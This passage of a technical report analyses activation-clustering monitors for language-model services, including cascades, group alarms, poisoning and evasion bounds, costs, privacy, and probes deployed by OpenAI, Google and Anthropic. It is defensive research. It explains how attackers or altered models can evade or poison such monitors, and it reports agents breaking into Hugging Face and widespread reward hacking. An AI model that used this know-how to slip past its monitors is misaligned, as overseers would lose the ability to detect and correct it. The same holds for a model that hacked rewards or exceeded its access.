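An activation monitor and a text classifier should overlap less in what they flag than two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. They tested a two-stage system on real Claude traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the final system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. For the second decision, they combined the probe's score with the text classifier's.

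At the same rates, the imaginary service would escalate 550,000 requests a day and flag 5,000. Even if the flagged requests included all 100 harmful ones, the precision would be only 2%. This may be acceptable when an alarm blocks an answer, but too low when a person has to investigate each one. Cunningham and colleagues trained both stages to recognise particular harms, mainly involving weapons, so an unsupervised first stage would probably have to escalate more requests to catch as many harmful ones.

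The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds. It relies on the probe alone when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. With the language model handling about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. A clustering monitor could not safely treat a very high score as final, because an extremely unusual request may be harmless, so it would have to send every alarm to the second stage.

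A second-stage reviewer who sees only the text may also well dismiss misbehaviour that the first stage caught correctly, if it left little evidence in the text. The system would then look precise while losing the cases that justified the activation monitor. Giving the reviewer other evidence, such as similar past requests or the results of rerunning the task, would help.

### Alarms on groups of requests

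Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several related anomalies. The simplest version counts them by account. Suppose a million accounts each send 10 requests a day, and each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of being anomalous. Raising an alarm for every anomaly would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, but only about 114 accounts would have three or more anomalies. In practice, anomalies from the same person are not independent. All 10 requests from someone who writes in Welsh might be anomalous, so the number of accounts flagged could be much higher.

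Stream clustering can instead group anomalies by similarity. If the 100,000 harmless anomalies each day were scattered at random over 50,000 small regions of activation space, each region would receive an average of two, and the chance that even one region would receive 20 in a day would be less than 1 in 100 million. Almost every group of 20 would therefore have a common cause, such as a new homework assignment, a product launch or an attack.

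Most of these causes would be harmless, but a reviewer can deal with a whole group at once. Suppose 50 new groups appear each day, one of them is harmful, and a reviewer reads five requests from each. Only 2% of the group alarms are true, but the reviewer finds the harmful group after at most 250 readings. With alarms on single requests at a 1% false positive rate, the reviewer would have to read 100,000 alarms a day, about 1,100 for each true one. Gao makes the related point that the operator bears the burden of false alarms per task, not per row of data. The number of new harmless groups per day is a guess, and an operator would have to measure it before relying on this comparison.

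Group alarms miss any harm that does not repeat. A single request for help with a serious attack may be the most important of the day, but it will never form a group, and neither will a hundred harmful requests on a hundred different subjects. When a group does form, the service has handled 19 requests before the 20th sets off the alarm. Reviewers can also miss harm when they read only a sample of the group. If only two requests in a group of 20 are harmful, a reviewer who reads five at random will miss both 55% of the time.

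An operator could combine group alarms with a very strict threshold for single requests. With a false alarm rate of 0.0009%, this threshold would add about 90 false alarms a day and catch isolated requests with extreme scores. It would still miss isolated harmful requests whose activations are only moderately unusual.

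## Adversaries who adapt to the monitor

A threshold calibrated on past traffic is useful only while harmful requests resemble earlier ones. People who want harmful output have a reason to change their requests once they know about the monitor. Training can also change the model's activations.

### Evaders, poisoners and altered models

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker can influence the data a system learns from. This separates evaders, who write a single request that the monitor already accepts, from poisoners, who send many requests to change what it will accept later. Language models add a further case, in which training has altered the activations so that misbehaviour no longer looks unusual.

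| Adversary | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Evader | The text of one request | Roughly what the monitor accepts |
| Poisoner | A large enough share of the requests in one cluster | Where the cluster lies and how it updates |
| Altered model | Part of the model's training | How the monitor scores activations |

An evader can replace some of this knowledge with trial and error. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* studies attackers who submit items to a fixed detector and see whether it accepts them. If the normal region is convex, so that a straight line between two normal points never leaves it, the attacker can find a nearly minimal change to a forbidden item in a manageable (polynomial) number of attempts. The attacker does not need to map the whole boundary, which can take far more attempts.

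This result doesn't transfer directly to activations, because a collection of spherical clusters usually isn't convex, even though each cluster is, and an evader chooses words rather than activations. The result still suggests that an operator should be careful about the feedback an attacker gets. If every alarm visibly blocks an answer, the attacker learns from each attempt whether it was detected. A silent alarm reveals less but lets the harmful answer reach the user.

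A poisoner may also want more alarms instead of fewer. In one of Rubinstein's experiments, attack messages full of legitimate words raised a spam filter's false positive rate to 40% when they made up 1% of its training data. Users might well turn off such a filter. An attacker could similarly flood a clustering monitor with strange but harmless requests, overwhelming the reviewers until the operator raised the alarm threshold.

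### How far a poisoner can move a cluster

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what a defender can guarantee for a very simple monitor. The monitor has one centre, the average of its data, and accepts any point within a fixed radius of that centre. Only accepted points update the centre. The attacker knows everything about the monitor and wants it to accept a particular harmful point outside the boundary.

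Because the detector discards points outside the boundary, each attack point can lie at most one radius from the current centre. If the detector averages all past points and started with n of them, the k-th attack point moves the centre by at most 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i attack points, the centre has moved D radii, where

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the minimum number of attack points:

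i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With n = 10,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs at least 190,855 points, since e³ is about 20.09. Each additional radius almost triples that number.

The detector is protected because it becomes harder and harder to move, but this also makes it slower to follow harmless changes. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, acknowledges that this makes the detector considerably less useful. If the detector instead keeps n fixed by removing an old or average point whenever it adds a new one, every attack point can move the centre by 1/n of a radius, so D = i/n.

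| Distance moved | Points needed if all past data count | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 3 radii | 190,855 | 30,000 |
| 5 radii | 1.5 million | 50,000 |
| 10 radii | 220 million | 100,000 |

Fading in DenStream has the same weakness as a fixed window, because a cluster's weight eventually stops growing. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored point nearest to each new one, hoping to preserve more of the original data. In their simulations the centre still moved steadily, and faster in higher dimensions.

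### An attacker with only part of the traffic

These figures assume that the attacker sends everything the detector sees. In practice, harmless requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the points. An attack point pushes the centre forward by up to one radius, divided by n, while an average harmless point pulls it back by its current displacement D, also divided by n. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so however long the attack lasts, the expected displacement is at most

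D ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

| Attacker's share | Maximum expected displacement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 radii |
| 10% | 0.11 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius |
| 75% | 3 radii |

Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web traffic and 20 kinds of attack. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. They simulated one attack predicted to need 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. These shares were low because every attack lay less than 0.2 radii outside the boundary. An operator would have to measure the same distance for harmful activations to know how much protection the formula predicts.

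Splitting traffic into many small clusters makes poisoning easier, because ν is then the attacker's share of one cluster, not of the whole service. In the running example, 1,000 requests a day are only 0.01% of the traffic. But if they all go to a cluster that receives 1,000 harmless requests a day, ν is 50%, and the centre could move one radius. With 3,000 requests a day, it could move three radii.

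The formula also assumes that the detector goes on accepting every harmless point. Once the boundary has moved far enough to exclude some of them, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack can speed up. Kloft and Laskov's solution is to restore a safe earlier version and pause learning if the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound then becomes

D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

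With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 before. But an α of 0.5% would mean 50,000 false alarms a day in the running example. The operator would also have to measure α for each cluster, because a small cluster could reject all 1,000 of its harmless requests and raise the overall false positive rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

The bounds are conservative because they assume an all-knowing attacker. But they are optimistic in assuming that the average of harmless traffic stays constant, which it doesn't in practice, and in leaving out attackers who start a new cluster instead of moving an existing one.

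They also assume a fixed radius. CluStream sets each cluster's boundary at a multiple of its measured radius, so points near the edge can widen the boundary. If the multiple is 2 and a fifth of the points lie at the boundary on all sides, the radius settles at twice its original value. If a quarter or more of the points lie there, the radius grows without limit. DenStream is safer in this respect because it caps the radius.

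### A more robust detector for network traffic

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies how an attacker could poison a detector that monitors traffic volumes on a computer network. The detector uses PCA to learn the main patterns of normal traffic and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them. An attacker can send extra traffic along one route while the detector is learning, so that PCA treats large swings there as normal. The detector may then miss a later attack that floods that route.

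Nelson's thesis gives the results for Abilene, an American research network with 144 such routes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. When extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% if the poisoner could see the traffic on one link, and 38% if the poisoner knew the traffic on all of them.

The robust version uses a form of PCA that is less sensitive to extreme values. It sets its threshold from the median and the typical distance from the median, instead of the mean and standard deviation, so a few huge values can't move the threshold far. At any given level of poisoning, it missed about half as many attacks as the original. Without poisoning, it performed only slightly worse.

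The researchers also simulated patient attackers, who increase the extra traffic a little each week while the detector retrains on whatever it accepted the week before. When the extra traffic grew 5% a week, the ordinary detector missed half the attacks after three weeks. At 2% a week, it missed more than half after ten weeks, while the robust detector missed fewer than 20%. When the extra traffic grew faster, the robust detector got worse at first and then recovered, because it rejected more and more of the poisoned data.

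These multi-week results come from synthetic traffic with a stable normal pattern. Nelson used synthetic traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the ordinary detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attack. Traffic to a language model service also shifts, for example during tax season or after a product launch, so the robust detector's advantage could be smaller there. The attack that worked best on the ordinary detector was the least effective against the robust one, which suggests that an attack designed for the robust detector might do better. Nelson leaves open what the most damaging attack on the robust detector would be.

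### Defences for a clustering monitor

A stream-clustering monitor could use several defences against poisoning, most of which make it slower to accept harmless changes.

A monitor can run a frozen reference beside the adaptive one. A poisoner cannot move the frozen reference, so any requests that the poisoner has trained the adaptive one to accept will be among those that only the frozen one rejects. Finding them there takes review work. In the earlier spreadsheet example, 1,000 poisoned requests would make up 0.2% of the 500,000 to review each day. A reviewer who samples by cluster would find them quickly if they formed their own cluster, but not if they had joined a cluster full of harmless spreadsheet requests.

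**Limits on each account's influence.** Suppose a cluster receives 10,000 harmless requests a day from 5,000 accounts, and a poisoner with ten accounts sends another 10,000. The poisoner then has a 50% share of the requests, which is enough to move the cluster's centre a full radius. If each account can update the cluster only twice a day, the poisoner's share of the updates falls to 0.2%, and the centre can move at most 0.002 radii. The poisoner would need 5,000 accounts to regain a 50% share.

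The same limit slows learning from large customers. Suppose a company sends 2,000 requests a day of a new, harmless kind from one account, and only two a day count. With DenStream's cut-off of 20 and a half-life of a week, the new cluster takes 47 days to become established, compared with less than an hour without the limit. The monitor could raise 94,000 false alarms in the meantime.

**Delayed and reviewed updates.** Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, perhaps for 24 hours, and checking the false positive rate before the detector learns from it. Delay has a provable benefit even without the check. Nelson analysed a detector that averages all past data but updates only T times during an attack. Measured in radii, the minimum number of attack points is

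i ≥ n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

For n = 10,000 and D = 3, this gives about 344,000 points with ten updates and 2.55 million with four. With three updates the attack is impossible, because each update moves the centre by less than a radius. However, every day of delay adds 500,000 false alarms in the spreadsheet example. Human review takes longer still, and a reviewer may approve poisoned requests if each looks harmless on its own.

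A trimmed average drops the most extreme values before averaging, such as the highest and lowest 10% in each coordinate. How much this helps depends on the direction of the attack. For example, if a cluster has 40 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a boundary 8 units from the centre, a poisoner with 10% of the points can move the ordinary average about 0.9 units. Trimming reduces this to about 0.2 if the movement is along a single coordinate. If the movement is spread evenly over all 40, the attack points are only moderately far from the centre in each coordinate, so trimming keeps most of them and the centre moves about 1.1 units, further than without trimming.

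Some estimators work better in high dimensions, but they usually need several passes over stored points, and a micro-cluster stores only totals. Trimming can also discard real change. If 8% of a cluster's users start phrasing their requests differently, the monitor may drop their vectors, so it would adapt slowly to the new phrasing and keep raising alarms.

The operator could hide the random matrix that compresses the activations, so that attackers can't calculate exact distances. But Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, and they know of no strong security guarantees from this kind of secret randomness.

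Keeping the projection matrix secret would probably help only a little. At 200 dimensions, the typical error in a squared distance is about 10%, so a point whose true squared distance is 30% below the limit would pass under almost any matrix. Secrecy would therefore create uncertainty only near the limit. Using 20 dimensions would raise the error to about 32% and extend that uncertainty to more points, but more harmless requests would then exceed the limit. If the matrix were changed regularly, the monitor would have to relearn its clusters each time, because it can't convert its old centres to the new coordinates, and it could miss any drift that happened during the change.

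### When the model itself has changed

Most of these defences are irrelevant if training has altered the model so that its misbehaviour produces activations the monitor accepts, because the attacker then doesn't need to move any cluster. Someone could deliberately supply a model altered in this way. It could also happen by accident if an operator used the monitor's alarms as a training signal, since the model might learn to avoid the alarms without giving up the behaviour.

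Researchers have evaded internal monitors of language models in controlled tests. Min and colleagues tested their own detector against three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, built by an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked. The detector caught every attack when the attacker didn't try to evade it. At the strongest evasion setting, it missed 76.5% of attacks for one backdoor, 16.5% for another and 4.0% for the third. A version of the detector that read only one layer missed many more, between 35% and 98.5%.

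Combining layers therefore gave protection, but the amount varied greatly between backdoors that produced the same behaviour. Min and colleagues suggest that the two lower figures had reached a ceiling, and that hiding these backdoors any better would have stopped them from working reliably. They didn't test adaptive jailbreaks or prompt injections, where the attacker controls only the input.

A frozen set of harmless activations does not guarantee detection here, because the altered model may produce activations that fit the set. The operator can instead control who trains the model, keep the alarms out of the training signal, and test the model's behaviour directly after each update.

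### Raising the attacker's effort

A monitor can be worth using even if a determined attacker could beat it. Kloft and Laskov argue that on a busy website, sending enough traffic to poison a detector could cost more than most criminals would pay. Limiting each account's influence similarly forces the poisoner in the earlier example to run 5,000 accounts instead of ten. Many people who send harmful requests probably wouldn't bother, and creating thousands of accounts might trigger other checks.

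This argument is weaker if one success is reusable. An evader who finds wording that works can share it with thousands of people, who can then use it without effort. Someone who alters the model does the work once, during training, and the change helps every later request evade the monitor. The operator then needs to discover and block the method quickly, which is harder if nothing showed that the monitor had failed.

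Adding more monitors doesn't necessarily make an attacker work harder. Nelson and colleagues built a detector for email viruses in which a classifier checked only the messages that a novelty detector had flagged. This cut false positives from 16–19% to 1% or less. Nelson later realised that the detector was easier to evade than they had intended, because a virus could escape by fooling either stage. A clustering monitor that sends its alarms to a text classifier has the same problem. If either one could raise an alarm alone, an attacker would have to fool both, but the operator would also receive the false alarms of both.

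It is also hard to predict from tests of the individual parts how such combinations will behave under attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), who study drift detectors for malware, note that it is still unclear how poisoning and evasion affect a drift detector and a classifier used together.

An operator could measure how much effort it takes to evade the monitor instead of assuming it. The operator would give testers a limited number of accounts and requests and limited information about the monitor, then record how the detection rate falls as those limits are raised. In the Abilene experiments, to make the ordinary detector miss half of all attacks, a poisoner had to increase traffic by about 18% in a single week, or by only 5% a week for three weeks. A one-week test would have made the detector look considerably safer than it was.

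## Computing and review costs, and the monitors now in use

Frozen reference sets, delayed updates and human approval make a clustering monitor harder to poison, but each has drawbacks for the operator. The distance calculations take very little compute. Copying activations out of a busy server is more demanding, and paying people to read the alarms can cost far more than running the language model.

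### Computing distances

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the 8-billion-parameter model in the running example needs about 16 billion. Comparing one activation with one cluster centre takes about 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 operations. Comparing it with 1,000 centres takes 8.2 million per token, or 0.05% of the model's own computation. Across the whole service, the comparisons take about a trillion operations a second, which a single AI chip can handle.

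The cost depends on the distance measure and on how far the operator compresses the vectors:

| What the monitor computes for each token | Operations | Share of the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to 1,000 centres | 8.2 million | 0.05% |
| The same at all 32 layers | 262 million | 1.6% |
| Euclidean distance after compression to 50 dimensions | 0.5 million | 0.003% |
| Mahalanobis distance with one covariance matrix for all clusters | 42 million | 0.26% |
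| Mahalanobis distance with a separate matrix for each cluster | 34 billion | 210% |

Giving every cluster its own covariance matrix would take twice as much computation as running the model itself. Compressing the activations to 50 dimensions makes this design practical, reducing the computation to about 5.4 million operations. If a monitor reads one token per request instead of all 1,000, every figure in the table falls by a factor of 1,000.

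### Capturing activations from a live model

The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no arithmetic. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* therefore puts a probe's overhead close to zero, but this is not true of the service as a whole. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of attaching a probe to Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. Beam uses about 23 billion parameters for each token and the probe has about 350,000, so the probe adds about 0.0015% to the arithmetic.

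When the probe shared one of Beam's four GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less text with 64 people using it at once. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Some of this delay came from scheduling, and some came from a safety choice to hold back each token until the probe had scored it.

Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%. But the operator then pays for 25% more hardware, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. Sharing a GPU is more cost-effective at this scale, unless one extra GPU can serve several copies of the model.

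*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library with two kinds of probe. An inline probe runs while the model waits and can stop the request. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue while the model keeps running. The delay from inline probes grows with the number of vectors they read. If copying and scoring one vector takes 0.1 milliseconds, reading one layer adds 0.1 milliseconds to each generated token, and reading 32 layers adds 3.2 milliseconds. A clustering monitor could probably avoid much of this delay by running asynchronously, because most of its alarms would go to a reviewer instead of stopping an answer.

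Much of the difficulty is in matching each activation to the request it came from. Serving software such as vLLM processes many users' requests together, mixing pieces of long prompts with single new tokens from other conversations. The mixture changes at every step, so Khatri's library recomputes the matching each time. A monitor can also read the wrong vectors without anyone noticing. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, the obvious place to read the residual stream gives only the output of the layer's feed-forward module, and a clustering monitor would still form normal-looking clusters from it.

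Shared processing also limits how quickly an alarm can stop a response. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually appears after the alarm. If the software waits for a slow probe, every request in the batch waits too.

The library also creates a separate copy of the probe for each request and keeps the copies' memories apart, so one user's text can't affect the score of another user's text. These features suit probes better than stream clustering, which depends on shared memory. An operator would have to send vectors from the separate copies to a common clustering process.

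The other feature is that a full queue discards its oldest entries by default. A probe that misses a few tokens may still detect a harmful request, but a clustering monitor that loses data in every surge would undercount whatever caused the surge, which could be an attack. The library counts the discarded entries, so the operator could at least tell when the cluster shares were unreliable.

### Storage and several servers

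One layer's raw activations take up 82 terabytes a day, while the summaries of 1,000 micro-clusters take up about 33 megabytes in total, even with 64-bit numbers and no compression. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 30 days of raw activations costs about $49,000 a month, and keeping the summaries costs almost nothing.

A service of this size would run on many servers. Because micro-cluster totals can be added, each server could cluster its own traffic and send its totals to a coordinator, which merges clusters with nearby centres. The servers must use the same compression and the same version of the model, or their centres won't be comparable. They must also fade old data to the same moment before the coordinator adds their totals. Each server should report only what has arrived since its last report, or the coordinator will count old requests again.

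Merging can also lose the groups that the monitor is meant to find. Suppose 20 similar harmful requests arrive in a day and spread at random over 100 servers. The chance that at least one server receives three or more of them is only about 10%. A server that receives one or two might delete them as strays before reporting them to the coordinator, so servers need to report their stray points as well as their established clusters.

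With one vector per request, it is simpler not to merge. At 50 dimensions and four bytes per number, 116 vectors a second amount to 23 kilobytes a second, and one machine could cluster them all. Even one vector per token would produce only 23 megabytes a second. Merging is worthwhile mainly when the vectors are uncompressed or when rules prevent the operator from moving data between countries.

### What stored activations reveal about users

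Activations can contain personal information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned activations from Anthropic's Claude models into written descriptions. Some descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation, which the model had inferred from the conversation. An operator should therefore protect stored activations about as carefully as the text they came from.

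Even if a monitor keeps only running totals, those totals can still expose individual activations. If a micro-cluster has only one member, its total is that member's activation vector. Larger clusters can also leak a vector if the monitor saves its totals every minute and only one request joins a cluster in that minute, because subtracting the earlier total from the later one gives that request's vector. Compression discards some detail but may not remove personal information.

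An operator could refuse to save or share any cluster with fewer than, say, 20 accounts. This protects users with unusual requests, but it could also hide new kinds of misuse, which begin as small clusters. A reasonable compromise might be to keep small clusters in memory on one machine, delete them after a few weeks and make them available only to the automatic alarm.

Deletion is also awkward, because an operator asked to erase a user's data can't subtract a vector it no longer has. With a half-life of a week, the data's weight falls below 0.1% after ten weeks, which may not be soon enough.

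The operator also has to store the text of some requests. When the 20th similar request sets off an alarm, a reviewer will want to read the other 19. If they arrived at two a day, the operator must have kept the earliest for about ten days. Only requests that match no established cluster need to be stored. If these make up 0.1% of traffic, the operator stores 10,000 texts a day instead of 10 million. By default, Khatri's library logs the shape of an activation but not its values, and it removes the prompt before sending a report to another system. These defaults protect privacy but would leave a reviewer with little to read.

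### When review costs more than computing

Gao counts the review burden and the losses from wrong interventions as part of a monitor's cost, along with delay and memory. The table uses rough prices to show how much difference this makes. It assumes that the model costs $0.10 per million tokens to run, a more capable reviewing model costs $2 per million and reads 2,000 tokens per request, and a human review costs $0.42, as in the earlier customer-service example.

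| Item | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Running the language model | $1,000 |
| Comparing every token with 1,000 centres | $0.50 |
| Making up for a 4.8% loss of output | $50 |
| Keeping one layer's raw activations for 30 days | $1,640 |
| Having a language model read 1% of requests | $400 |
| Having people read 1% of requests | $42,000 |

At these prices, human review costs as much as running the model when the monitor flags about 1 request in 4,200. Halving the cost of the distance calculations would save 25 cents a day, while a slightly better threshold could save thousands of dollars.

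Agents make review more expensive because their records are long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read this material, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the money presumably went on reading the message board files. METR was also unsure whether it could trust the AI reviewers' findings.

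Goodfire similarly argues that review by a second language model is slow and prohibitively expensive, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells interpretability tools. It notes that an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Even at a couple of thousand tokens each, it says, this would be like reading *War and Peace* more than a million times. Those transcripts would total about a trillion tokens, which would cost about $2 million to review at $2 per million tokens. A large company could afford this once, for a serious incident, but it would be much harder to justify every day, especially since real transcripts can be hundreds of times longer.

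### OpenAI's layers and the random sample

OpenAI has arranged its internal monitoring so that most activity never reaches an expensive reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four automated layers followed by people:

| Layer | Who or what examines the activity |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model-based reviewer |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
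| 3 | An automated investigation |
| Response | People |

The system monitors OpenAI's own use of its models, including every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The probes pass the activity they flag to the next layer, along with a random 5% of the rest. The random sample is a safeguard, since nobody would otherwise check the activity that a low-compute first stage does not flag.

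Suppose the running example used the same arrangement and its first stage flagged 1% of requests. The reviewer would read 495,000 of the other 9.9 million, or 5%. If it found 4 harmful requests among them, the best estimate of the total missed would be 4/0.05 = 80. If the first stage had caught 90 harmful requests that day, its estimated detection rate would be 90/170, or 53%.

The estimate is rough because it rests on four cases. A 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 22 to 205, which corresponds to a detection rate between 31% and 80%. Even with 60 missed requests, there would be a 5% chance that the sample contained none of them, so finding none would not prove that the monitor works. Combining the results over a month narrows the range considerably, as long as neither the traffic nor the monitor changes much.

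The estimate includes only the harm that the reviewer recognises in the sample. If the reviewer notices half of the harmful requests it reads, the true number missed is twice the estimate. If the harm shows up in activations but not in the text or actions, the estimate could be zero even if there were many cases. The operator can check the reviewer by planting known harmful examples in the sample.

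Random sampling is also expensive. In this example, the reviewer reads 100,000 flagged requests and almost five times as many unflagged ones, at a cost of about $2,000 a day. OpenAI's internal traffic may be small enough, or risky enough, to justify a 5% sampling rate. A public service would probably sample less and accept a slower estimate.

### Gemini's probes and very long inputs

Google has deployed activation probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them, which studied requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompt. The cascade described earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model, cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

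The main difficulty was prompt length. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in collections of computer code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
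| Attention probe in 10-token windows, keeping the highest result | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe that adds up its highest single-token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

As with the pooling methods discussed earlier, averaging diluted the signal from harmful requests, while short windows preserved it. Relying on the highest single scores also has a drawback with 900,000 tokens, because one misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm. Designers of a clustering monitor would face the same choice.

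Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. A stream-clustering monitor has an advantage here because it reads each vector once and doesn't need to hold a training set in memory.

Better designs did not solve the problem of attackers rewording their requests. When another model disguised harmful requests as part of a story, the probe the researchers selected missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The selected probe also read only the user's input, so it would not detect a model misbehaving in response to an ordinary request.

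Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude, also begins with a probe, which monitors the whole exchange, including the answer. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a more expensive classifier. If that classifier cost as much to run as the model it protects, running it on all traffic would double the computing bill, while running it only on the escalated exchanges would add about 5.5%.

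### A probe for cyber misuse

The probe that Alfano and colleagues attached to Beam is one of the most accurate so far. It reads one layer and carries a small memory from token to token, so its score reflects both the current token and what came before. They trained it on about a million labelled pieces of conversation, each containing one request, action or explanation. Labelling the pieces separately trains the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it.

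The probe's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. Part of this difference comes from the probe's looser threshold, since it flagged 10.8% of harmless pieces and Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. The probe's main advantage was in finding where the harm occurred, as the two were much closer at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

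The monitor was also fairly quick. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, it first raised an alarm before the first harmful piece in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168.

The researchers then replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had devised against Beam. An estimated 8.27% of attempts had succeeded without the probe, and 0.56% would have succeeded if the probe's alarms had blocked the answers. Gray Swan's attacking agent had never encountered the probe, so the result does not show how well the probe resists an attacker who adapts to it. Even without such adaptation, for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one recorded attempt succeeded without setting off an alarm.

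On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the probe flagged 0.56%. Three language models flagged between 0% and 0.09% of the same sessions. A rate of 0.56% is low for a monitor that checks every token of sessions up to a million tokens long, but in the running example it would mean 56,000 false alarms a day. The language models also did better than the probe on short, isolated requests at low false-alarm rates.

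Most of the effort behind such a probe goes into labels. A language model labeled each piece of conversation by answering a series of policy questions over several calls. Accuracy was still rising at a million pieces, so a better probe would need even more. Clustering avoids this labeling, but with either method, an update to the monitored model can force the operator to repeat part of the work. Duan points out that a text monitor is easier to reuse across models.

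### Google's statistical first pass

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a commercial product, has nearly the same structure as a clustering monitor but reads agents' records instead of activations. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the product, which was in private preview in September. A lightweight statistical pass scans all the traffic and picks out unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth.

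Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that looks up items in a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent repeatedly calls the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Every call is permitted and none produces an error, but the pattern is unusual. It might be theft of the shop's data or an employee preparing a report, so the system needs a second stage that can read the session.

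Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation in plain language and a recommended action. The detectors cover tool misuse, privilege abuse, failures that spread or repeat in loops, and agents that abandon their assigned role. The system also flags rapidly rising token use, which is as often a sign of a fault as of an attack. Google is working on letting customers describe their own anomalies in plain language and test the descriptions on past traffic.

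This is good evidence that a company considers the two-stage design practical, but it is not direct evidence about activations. Counting tool calls is far easier than interpreting 4,096 unlabelled numbers. The product also requires customers to log prompts and outputs, which reduces privacy somewhat but gives reviewers evidence they can understand.

### Where a clustering layer could help

Clustering might improve these systems in several places with few extra resources, though none of them has an obvious gap that only clustering could fill.

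The most direct way to use the clustering monitor is alongside the probes in the first layer. Probes would check for known harms, and the clustering monitor would send reviewers a fixed number of unusual requests, perhaps 1,000 a day. Fixing the number limits the cost of review. Reviewers could spend the same time reading 1,000 more requests chosen at random, so an operator should compare the two approaches.

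Clustering could also improve the sample of unflagged activity. Suppose the probes miss 20 harmful requests, which form a small cluster. A random 5% sample has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Reading five requests from each of 1,000 clusters would include some, and would take 5,000 readings instead of 495,000. This sample would be poor for estimating the total missed, though, because one harmful request among five from a cluster of 10,000 would count as 2,000 in the estimate. The operator would still need some purely random sampling for the estimate, and could use the clusters to find harmful requests that the probes missed.

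Clustering can also sort the alarms that probes already raise. If 56,000 false alarms a day fell into 300 groups, a reviewer could read five from each, or 1,500 in all. Brown and colleagues' monitor does something similar with text embeddings when it pools suspicious requests from different accounts.

Clusters might also show when a probe's threshold has stopped working. At the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations and 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment. An operator who saw the mix of clusters shift from the first kind of traffic towards the second could recalibrate before false alarms accumulated.

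Clustering is unsuitable for detecting behaviour that is already common. Goodfire tested three capable open models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the runs. A clustering monitor that learned from those runs would treat cheating as normal. Goodfire's probes avoid this because they look for a particular direction in the activations, which Goodfire found by comparing simple synthetic examples of code. Goodfire reports that the probes also catch some cheating that language models miss when they read the agents' reasoning.

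### Describing a flagged cluster in words

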